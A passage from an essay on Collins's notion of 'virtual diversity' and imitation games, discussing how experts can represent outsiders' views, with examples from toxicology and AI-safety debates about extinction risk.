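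They propose that scientists should usually learn the outsiders' perspective themselves, then represent it in scientific debate. They call this virtual diversity and want it to become a norm of science. For example, a toxicologist who wants to know whether a herbicide endangers farmworkers would talk with them until she understood how they really spray it, but she wouldn't have to become a farmworker herself. In AI safety, someone could spend a year among the language-processing specialists who complain that newcomers reinvent their methods, and then report back.

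The opposing view is that only people who have had an experience can represent it. If that were true without exception, social science would be nearly impossible. Collins and colleagues point out that even Sandra Harding, a philosopher who argues that people's social position affects what they can know, accepts that men can learn to think from the standpoint of women's lives. A more modest objection, which is harder to answer, is that the toxicologist decides which farmworkers to talk to and which of their complaints to pass on, and they aren't in the room to correct her mistakes.

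Participants in the adversarial collaboration learned to state their opponents' case well, which is much of what virtual diversity requires of scientists, but they hardly changed their estimates. An insider who can explain the sceptics' view is useful, but the view may still have no influence on the community's conclusions.

An imitation game could at least check the explanation. A safety researcher and several sceptics could each write down why extinction from AI is unlikely, and other sceptics could try to identify the researcher's answer. The researcher would have to retake the test every few years, because Collins's answer about the wind was out of date within ten years, though he was still sure it was right.
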